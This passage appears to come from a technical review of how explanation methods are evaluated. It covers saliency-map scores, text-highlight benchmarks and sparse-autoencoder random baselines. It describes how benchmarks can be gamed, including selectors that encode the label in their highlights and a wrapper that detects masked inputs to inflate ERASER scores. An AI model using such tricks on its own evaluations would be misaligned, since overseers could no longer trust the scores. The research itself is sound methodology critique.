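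Replacing Score-CAM's usual scaling of each grid with tanh would make the effect harder to interpret, because the network would score differently masked photographs and the resulting weights could contain new information about the network. Applying tanh only to the finished map of ordinary Score-CAM would show how much of the gain came from the change of scale.

Poppi and colleagues responded to the problem with a combined score, ADCC. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

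$$\mathrm{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Complexity is the average value of the map. Coherency measures how well the map agrees with a second map, which the same method computes from the photograph multiplied by the first map. Fake-CAM always produces the same map, so its coherency is perfect. But that map's average value is 50,175/50,176, which makes the middle fraction about 50,000 and the whole score about 0.006 per cent.

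ADCC penalizes Fake-CAM for being bright rather than for being empty, so a dimmer empty map can still score well. A map with one pixel at 0, one at 1 and all the others at 0.5, the same for every photograph, contains no information about the network. Its coherency is 1 and its complexity is 0.5. If the network's confidence falls by 30 per cent on the dimmed photographs, the map's ADCC is 68 per cent, well above Grad-CAM's 53.52 on VGG-16.

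### Explanations that never change

A constant map does even better on stability scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of an explanation $\Phi$ as the most it can change when the input moves by a distance of at most $r$:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\;\lVert\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\rVert$$

An explanation that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. Dividing every map by ten also divides its max-sensitivity by ten, even though the heat maps look identical once a program rescales them for printing.

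For this reason Yeh and colleagues use sensitivity together with a second score, infidelity. The tester changes the input by some amount $\delta$, for instance by removing a square patch, and checks how well the explanation predicts the change in the output $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\delta\cdot\Phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-\delta))\big)^2\Big]$$

A map of zeros implies that removing patches never changes the output, so its infidelity is high whenever removing them does. Yeh and colleagues then asked whether an explanation can become more stable without becoming more like a useless constant one. They prove that averaging explanations over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, gives a sensitivity no higher than the average sensitivity at those inputs. Under further conditions, averaging also lowers infidelity.

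On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On large photographs, it mostly reduced sensitivity. For gradient times input, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. For Guided Backpropagation, infidelity stayed at 0.15.

A small experiment suggests that better scores may not be enough to help people understand a model. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of birds and frogs with a caption beside each animal, so that one network relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and said which of the two each network was using. They were right 47 per cent of the time with the gradient and 50 per cent with SmoothGrad, although smoothing had lowered the infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. With 32 answers for each method, that is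 a difference of one answer, and guessing would also give 50 per cent. With a map designed to minimize infidelity, people were right 88 per cent of the time. But that map came from testing what happened when either half of the picture changed, which was very close to the question participants had to answer.

### Two meanings of fidelity

Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the raw map, whereas Yeh and colleagues compare the map's predictions with the model's output. Ye and Farnia's conclusion that SmoothGrad gains stability but loses fidelity therefore only seems to contradict the result above.

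The two measures can disagree on a function of one variable, such as $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$, which climbs steadily with small, fast ripples. At $x=0$ the gradient is 6, because the point lies on the steep side of a ripple. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 averages the ripples away and gives 1. By Ye and Farnia's definition, smoothing has caused a fidelity error of 5. But between $x=-1$ and $x=0$, the function rises by only 0.97. The smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 1 and the raw gradient predicts a rise of 6, so smoothing lowers the squared error from about 25 to less than 0.001.

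The raw gradient still correctly describes what a tiny change at $x=0$ would do. More noise also eventually removes real structure along with the ripples. Ye and Farnia's upper bound on instability approaches zero as the noise grows, and with enough noise the photograph hardly affects the average, so the map becomes nearly constant.

They compared maps from separately trained networks by SSIM and by the overlap (intersection over union) of the 500 highest-ranked pixels. Smoothing raised the gradient's SSIM from 0.163 to 0.227 and its overlap from 0.061 to 0.122. Two random sets of 500 pixels would overlap by about 0.005, so the maps have something in common, but it may come from the photograph rather than from anything both networks learned.

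For Grad-CAM, SSIM fell from 0.872 to 0.846 while the overlap rose from 0.110 to 0.158. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM values to Grad-CAM's concentrated, blocky patterns. A researcher who reported only SSIM would conclude that Grad-CAM was already very stable and that smoothing made it less stable.

### Smoothing the network instead of the map

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, apply the blur inside the network. They start with adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it. They then insert a block after the first group of layers. The block blurs the network's internal grids, mixes them and adds the result to the originals. Because this changes the network itself, it isn't post-processing, and a smoother map may correctly describe the changed network.

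The table compares three networks, using plain gradient maps. Output stability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the network's output.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, larger photographs (ImageNette) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
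| Output stability, ImageNette (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ROAD removal score, ImageNette (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Readers' rating of sufficiency, 1 to 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Readers' rating of trust, 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The ratings come from 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, who saw maps of small photographs and pictures of clothing without knowing which network had produced each map. They rated whether the explanation was enough to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

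Bhusal and colleagues present the higher ratings as a sign of better explanations. But readers trusted the most accurate networks least, which were right about ten percentage points more often than the others on both collections. Greater trust in the adversarially trained networks may be partly justified, since they cope much better with misleading alterations. Readers couldn't have known that from the maps, however, and they praised the smoothed maps for matching the object, which is a matter of plausibility.

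Almost all of the gain in trust came with adversarial training, and the smoothing block added only 0.06. The study lacked a useful control, an ordinary network's map with a simple blur. If readers trusted that map just as much, the higher ratings would come from how the maps look, not from the new training.

### Highlights that spell out the answer

In some text classifiers, a selector picks a few words and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. The selected words serve as the explanation, and high accuracy seems to confirm that they were good evidence.

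Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe how this can fail. The selector can classify a film review itself, then highlight a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. A predictor that learns this code will be as accurate as the selector.

The highlighted full stop does contain information, since it reveals that the answer was "positive". But the reader can already see the answer. If she knows the text $x$ and the answer $\hat y$, she can work out the highlight herself, so it tells her nothing further about the model:

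$$I(M;E\mid x,\hat y)=0$$

Unlike post-processing, a label code needs the model's answer, which a program given only the map and the input may not have. The control for such an explanation therefore has to be given the answer too, because random highlights would be too easy to beat.

Training can produce a label code that nobody designed. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, which trains the selector and predictor together. When L2X could select only one pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, the predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. One pixel is too little to show a digit, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position. Choosing among 784 positions can convey up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input features fully determine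 the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty for selecting more features never selects more than one.

Joint training can also hide an input that decides which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to highlight either the scan or the X-ray without highlighting troponin itself. The predictor can infer the level from the choice, but a doctor who sees only the highlighted scan doesn't learn why it was relevant.

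### How the shape of a mask gives away the class

Information can also leak from an honest explanation when a tester removes the pixels that it highlights. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this for tests that retrain the network, such as ROAR. Let $Y$ be the class, $B$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the picture after the tester has filled the gaps. Then

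$$I(x';Y)=I(x';Y\mid B)+I(Y;B)-I(Y;B\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the tester wants to measure: how much the picture adds for someone who already knows the mask. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last is the part of the mask's information that the filled picture does not reveal.

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, with both equally likely. A good explanation marks the object, and the tester paints the marked pixels black. The mask contains one bit of information about the class, and the black patch makes the mask visible, so the last term is zero. The retrained network predicts "left" whenever the patch is on the left and stays perfectly accurate. ROAR rates this correct explanation as a failure because removing the highlighted pixels didn't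 reduce accuracy.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD, uses noisy interpolation to make it hard for the network to detect where the mask was. The ranking of methods then depends less on whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first. It also changes little if the tester skips retraining, which cuts computing time by up to 99 per cent. The leak can't disappear completely, because the mask and the remaining picture both depend on the class and so must share some information.

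*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak by using masks chosen without regard to the image, its label or the explanation. The tester deletes the masked patches and checks whether the importance the explanation gave them corresponds to the fall in the model's output. Because the explanation doesn't influence the masks, they can't carry a code from it.

### A judge that has never seen the code

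ROAR can't detect the code of full stops and commas, because the retrained network learns it too. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed a different evaluation model, EVAL-X. They train it to predict the label from inputs in which each element is hidden with probability one half, regardless of what the input contains. EVAL-X learns how the visible elements relate to the label, but it can't learn the selector's code because the selector plays no part in choosing which elements it sees during training.

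The table shows results on handwritten digits. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method, in which the predictor also learns from random masks.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X does barely better than guessing when given the single pixels L2X selects, which reveals that L2X's choice of pixel encodes the label. REAL-X loses only 7 points. In a separate test with 50 chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked REAL-X's highlights first almost every time, but this mainly shows the highlights were plausible.

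Hsia and colleagues defeated EVAL-X in two ways on film reviews. They counted a code as detected if accuracy with EVAL-X was more than 10 per cent lower than with the method's own predictor. For their first code, they counted how often each word appeared in positive and negative training reviews, then highlighted the words in each review most typical of the model's answer. EVAL-X was right 83.7 per cent of the time with ten words and 92.4 per cent with 100, almost the same as the original 92.5. With one word it was right only 61.5 per cent of the time, so EVAL-X still detects a very short code of this kind.

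Their second code searches for a word that makes EVAL-X itself give the desired answer. This is trivial with direct access to EVAL-X. Without access, they trained four imitations of it on the same public data and combined their votes. These highlights escaped detection on both of EVAL-X's measures at 50 words or more.

The word-count code is less obviously empty than highlighting a full stop, because "brilliant" is evidence that a review is positive and EVAL-X is designed to measure evidence for the label. But the program would highlight the same words for any model that gave the same answer, whether that model relied on "brilliant" or on the name of the director. EVAL-X can therefore give a high score to an explanation that highlights good evidence for the answer but doesn't show how the model reached it.

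### A definition of encoding, and its limits

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) answers the criticism of EVAL-X by formally defining encoding. An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs the selector chose helps predict the label beyond what the values of those inputs provide.

One of their examples uses three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. A selector highlights $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, so it behaves like the selector that hid the troponin level. Someone who knows only that $a$ is 1 should be 70 per cent sure that the label is 1. If she also knows that the selector chose $a$, she can infer that $c$ is 1 and be 90 per cent sure.

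EVAL-X ignores the choice and uses the 70 per cent. Its score is the average log probability it assigns to the true label, which the table shows in bits for four selectors.

| Selector highlights | Encodes? | EVAL-X score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | No | −0.47 |
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ | Yes | −0.64 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.88 |
| Always $c$ | No | −1.00 |

A selector that doesn't encode gets the best score, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the selector may highlight only one input, the encoding selector scores higher. Practical explanations nearly always have such a limit, because people want short ones. This helps reconcile the proof with Hsia and colleagues' results, since their codes also highlight a limited number of words. The proof also assumes that EVAL-X uses the exact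 probabilities, while Hsia and colleagues measured the accuracy of a trained network.

Puli and colleagues measure the encoding directly, as the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the highlighted values. In the coin example this is 0.15 bits. They use the measure in a new score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They found encoding with this score in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

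A selector that always highlights the first word doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. STRIPE-X's strict ranking must therefore place it above any encoding selector, however useful the encoding selector's highlights are. A tester who has ruled out codes still needs another way to rule out constant explanations.

### Changing the model and keeping the explanation

ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses two removal scores. Let $e$ be the highlighted words, $x\setminus e$ the rest of the text and $f(\hat y\mid\cdot)$ the model's confidence in its original answer. In the form that Hsia and colleagues use, where higher is better for both,

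$$\text{sufficiency}=f(\hat y\mid e)-f(\hat y\mid x),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(\hat y\mid x)-f(\hat y\mid x\setminus e).$$

If the model is 70 per cent confident that a review is positive, and 40 per cent confident without the highlighted words, the comprehensiveness is 0.3. Adding the two scores cancels out the confidence on the full text, so their sum can't exceed 1.

Both scores depend on how the model responds to incomplete texts, which look quite different from normal ones. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by training a second network, the case detector, to recognize whether a text is complete, consists only of highlighted words or has had those words removed. For incomplete texts, it also identifies the answer that the model gave to the full text. They then wrapped the original model in a program that uses the detector as follows:

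- If the text is complete, the original model answers as usual.
- If the text contains only highlighted words, the program reports 100 per cent confidence in the original answer.
- If the highlighted words are missing, the program reports zero confidence in the original answer.

On film reviews, wrapping left the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, unchanged at 92.4. The explanations of complete reviews typically stayed the same too. The table shows the scores before and after wrapping, with the top 10 per cent of words highlighted.

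| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

Nearly all the gain is in comprehensiveness. The original model's confidence already averaged 85.8 per cent when it was given only the highlighted words, which left little room to improve sufficiency. Without those words, its confidence was still 77.7 per cent, and the wrapper reduced this to almost zero.

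Random highlights on the wrapped model score higher than every real explanation on the original one. Wrapping also raises their sum the most, by 0.82 compared with 0.45 to 0.73 for the real methods. This control shows that the gain has nothing to do with the explanations. Hsia and colleagues report identical figures for random words on a second collection of texts, BoolQ, which may be a copying error. But the pattern also holds on a third collection, MultiRC, where random words on the wrapped model reach a sum of 0.47, while the best real explanation of the original model reaches 0.11.

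Unlike post-processing, which changes only the map, wrapping changes only the model. The resulting score is also harder to call wrong. The wrapped model loses all confidence when the highlighted words are missing, so the score correctly measures how it handles incomplete reviews. But users submit complete reviews, and on those the model works exactly as it did before.

One response is to include randomly masked texts in the model's training, so that incomplete texts are no longer unusual. Hsia and colleagues mention an earlier proposal of this kind. Training this way makes the scores more meaningful for an honest model, but it wouldn't stop someone from adding a case detector afterwards.

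The wrapper works only if the person who submits the explanation also controls the model, so nobody could use it in a comparison of explanation methods on a model that the tester supplies. Hsia and colleagues don't regard the wrapper as cheating. They argue that benchmarks exist so that people will try to raise their scores, and that on a good benchmark, people can do this only by making real progress. Their example is image classification, where lowering the error rate on a standard collection of photographs required better computer vision.

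## Random baselines for features found inside language models

An explanation of a language model is often a list of internal features, each with a short description such as "expressions about deadlines". Researchers usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder and then score them, but a high score may not mean that anyone has learned about the model. To check, a tester can compare the score with that of a control in which either parts of the autoencoder or the language model itself has random weights. These two controls test different things.

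### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this list $h$ has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than the list has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few features are active at once.

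A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activations into strengths $z$ for a large number of candidate features, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping most of $z$ at zero. The oldest design encourages these zeros with a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested sets of features of increasing size.

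### Four common scores

Reconstruction is usually measured by explained variance, which is 0 if the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average activations and 1 if it rebuilds them perfectly:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2}$$

Very simple methods can reconstruct activations well. In *stefanhex s shortform*, stefanhex sorted activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, which explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance. A good reconstruction can also lose much of the information the model uses to predict text. In *lucius bushnaq s shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

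In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A second model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.

Sparse probing tests whether single features match known concepts, such as a person's profession. The tester picks the feature whose average strength differs most between passages with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. Random guessing scores 0.5.

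In causal editing, a tester changes the features and observes the effect on the model. In the RAVEL test, the tester replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The score is the average of how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else. An edit that does nothing therefore scores about 0.5, because it gets 0 for the change and 1 for preservation.

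### Freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random directions determine what each feature responds to. The threshold for becoming active and the decoder still learn.
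- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained all versions on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Meta's Llama-3-8B. In their main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoders' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

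No single baseline achieved all three results. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 candidate features and about 160 active at a time.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
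| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder produced the probing score but is poor at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder produced the editing score but is well behind on probing. If a new autoencoder had to beat each baseline on every score, the trained one would fall short only on editing, where it trails the soft-frozen decoder by 0.008.

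At the other two layers, the similar editing scores of the baselines and the trained autoencoders are less informative, because even the trained autoencoders score only 0.51 to 0.53, barely above an edit that does nothing. In one Llama run, a JumpReLU autoencoder with a frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained version.

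Across all three layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of one-feature probing and editing. With three runs each, the remaining 19 don't establish that the versions are equal. Some gaps are also close to the precision of the scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one fixed autoencoder repeatedly and estimated that two single runs must differ by 0.035 in one-feature probing, or 0.016 in automated interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. A probing gap of 0.03 in a single run could therefore be chance, while the interpretability gap is probably real but small.

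### How much the frozen baselines still learn

All three frozen baselines take their input from the trained model's activations, so even a random encoder responds to distinctions the model has learned. An edge map, by contrast, contains no information about the network.

Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, and interpretability and probing scores use only the strengths $z$, which come from the encoder. Freezing the encoder is therefore a stricter control for these two scores. It makes interpretability much lower, with only about 30 per cent of features scoring above 0.7. The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder has an average score of 0.88.

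On probing, the frozen encoder keeps a little over 60 per cent of the trained autoencoder's margin over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the number of features, since some will match a concept by chance. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, but the best of 73,728 random directions, which is the one the probe selects, reaches about 0.09.

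The directions in the soft-frozen decoder can still move considerably. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of 0.6, about 30 times the typical chance value, with any direction at right angles to that start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any decoder direction could reach a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$. But that calculation concerns exact alignment, and partial alignment may be enough for a useful edit.

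Their own test of stricter limits supports this. Editing still scored 0.681 with a minimum cosine of 0.95, but only 0.562 with the decoder completely frozen from the same kind of random start. That drop of 0.119 is three times the difference between the 0.95 limit and full training. Probing scores rose instead, from 0.637 at the 0.95 limit to 0.669 with the frozen decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because ordinary training may work in a similar way. After 5 per cent of training in one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, but most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. They suggest that autoencoders may get much of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. If so, good scores don't show that the directions are the ones the model uses. They present their results as a critique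 of the evaluation rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and the evidence supports that narrower reading.

### Testing autoencoders on features known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent.

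Those percentages count every feature equally, although the most common was active about 6 times in 100 and the rarest about 3 times in a million. The autoencoders recovered almost only the common ones. With this distribution, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. TopK's percentage therefore understates its result, and even the other three may have found many of the most active features.

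In a second version, all features were equally common, so rarity can't explain the results. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. This is the clearest evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require the right features. TopK's success may not carry over to real models, since its frozen versions on Gemma were again competitive with the trained one.

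Chanin used artificial data to test the scores themselves. Among 35 trained autoencoders, those that recovered the true features better also tended to do better on sparse probing. The rank correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 on tasks that mixed features within and beyond the autoencoder's capacity, so probing does track quality, though imprecisely.

Two other scores failed badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well switching off selected features removes a bias from a classifier, such as the assumption that doctors are male. An autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test switched off 500 features, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On a real model, with that many features switched off, both SCR and a related score, targeted probe perturbation, fell as training continued.

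### Autoencoders trained on a random language model

The other control randomizes the language model instead of the autoencoder, like the weight tests for image classifiers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used it in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, on open models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on three kinds of randomized model. The first replaced every weight with a random value, keeping the mean and variance of the trained weights. The second kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomized the rest. The third used the weights from before training began.

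Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a method called fuzzing, in which a language model uses a feature's description to judge whether the right tokens are marked in a passage. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest ones. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

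That last result suggests that the interpretable features come from the input tokens. Even in a random model, a token has the same vector every time, and some trace of that vector survives the random layers, so the autoencoder can learn a feature for that token. One such feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. It accurately detects a string of letters but reveals nothing the model has learned.

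Defenders of sparse autoencoders made this point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One contributor blamed the evaluation method and said he would bet that features from random networks are much worse. Another argued that single-token features are the easiest to describe and predict, so a random model full of them scores well. Contributors also recalled that Anthropic had tried a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token features and could make little sense of the others.

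Heap and colleagues' own data support the defenders. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has zero entropy. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

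An average score can hide such a difference. Suppose half of a trained model's features are single-token ones that score 0.9, and the other half are abstract ones that score 0.8. Suppose also that 80 per cent of a random model's features are single-token ones that score 0.9, and the rest are meaningless and score 0.6. The averages are 0.85 and 0.84. The defence therefore answers the criticism of the autoencoders, but it doesn't make the average score good evidence for them. Heap and colleagues don't claim more than that, and they recommend measuring how abstract features are.

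Whether the features are useful is a separate dispute. The AxBench study found that simple methods steer a model's output better than sparse autoencoders do, but *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply arguing that autoencoders can outperform these methods.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a counterpart in AI, where a complete analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation.

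The demonstration uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. It averages the activations over each sentence and tests whether their main patterns of variation correlate with the review being positive or negative. Several correlations pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, as about one in 20 would by chance. None remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, as the paper acknowledges.

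A probe trained on the same random activations also predicts the sentiment better than guessing. This is harder to attribute to chance, because the average over a sentence still reflects which words it contains, and words such as "terrible" are good evidence of a bad review. The probe uses real information about the text, but that information doesn't come from BERT's training.

A larger experiment compared trained BERT with 100 randomized copies on 1,000 sentences. Every trained layer predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the copies. In another experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, and its final layers clearly outperformed random layers that received the same trained embeddings.

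*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces many such failures to the fact that several explanations may fit the observations equally well, a deeper problem that better statistics alone can't solve. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Setting B to 1 by hand while the input is 0 shows that the first explanation is wrong, because the output changes even though that explanation gives B no role. Reconstruction scores have the same limitation, since very different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations.

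### How the testing procedure changes interpretability scores

Automated interpretability scores also depend on how the tester obtains them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four choices: the collection of texts, the random draw of example passages, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description. They also compared three autoencoder designs, and used four scores on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For every score on both models, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the autoencoder design did. For one score on Pythia, which measures how well a language model can simulate a feature's activity, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the design for less than 7 per cent.

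This matters most when selecting particular features. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw often overlapped with the ten from another no more than chance would predict. Averages vary less between draws. If the draw affects each feature independently, averaging over 250 features divides the variance it adds by 250. The small effect of design is also less surprising because all three designs were fully trained.

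However, a different collection of texts can shift the average itself. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. The average detection score, which resembles the score that Korznikov and colleagues used, ranged from 0.655 to 0.688. The detection range is about as large as the gap between their trained and soft-frozen autoencoders. They used the same texts for both autoencoders, so this doesn't affect their comparison, but a gap of that size between two papers with different texts could come from the texts alone.

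Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing, the main score in Heap and colleagues' study, was the least reliable. Rewording the descriptions changed fuzzing scores so much that stable differences between features accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, compared with 82 to 93 per cent for detection. Heap and colleagues also found similar detection scores for trained and random models, so their result doesn't rest on fuzzing alone. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure the right thing.

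### Which of these results involve a cosmetic gain

These experiments are controls, and they show that a score separates learned from random structure poorly or not at all. They do not test cosmetic changes in the strict sense, because each frozen autoencoder is a new explanation computed from the model's activations, and a random Pythia or BERT is a different model.

A purely cosmetic change can improve the oldest measure of sparsity, the sum of the feature strengths. Halving every strength in $z$ and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the sum but leaves the rebuilt activations exactly the same. The autoencoder looks sparser, although the same features are active on the same tokens. Fixing the length of the decoder directions prevents this, as does counting active features instead of adding up their strengths.

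Rewording a description can also be cosmetic, since it requires no further use of the model. A researcher who tried 20 wordings and kept the one with the best fuzzing score would probably report a gain, even if all 20 meant the same thing. The gain would be real if the chosen wording helped people predict when the feature is active. New example passages, however, have to be run through the model and may reveal something new about the feature. But keeping only the best of 20 draws would still raise the score by luck.

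## Benchmark designs that resist cosmetic gains

Random baselines reveal a weak score only after researchers have begun to use it. Testers can also design a benchmark so that post-processing a finished explanation map raises its score only slightly, or so that the results show how much the score rose.

### A definition of resistance

A score is resistant if no model-independent transformation raises its expected value. Few useful scores fully meet this standard. Rescaling a map doesn't change its deletion and insertion scores, but blurring it does. Sharpening a video after compression doesn't raise its score on VMAF NEG, Netflix's capped video metric, but sharpening it before compression still can.

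Testers can get closer by giving every map its best processing before they score it. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of transformations, and define

$$s^*(E)=\max_{T\in\mathcal T}\;\mathbb{E}\big[s(T(E,x))\big]$$

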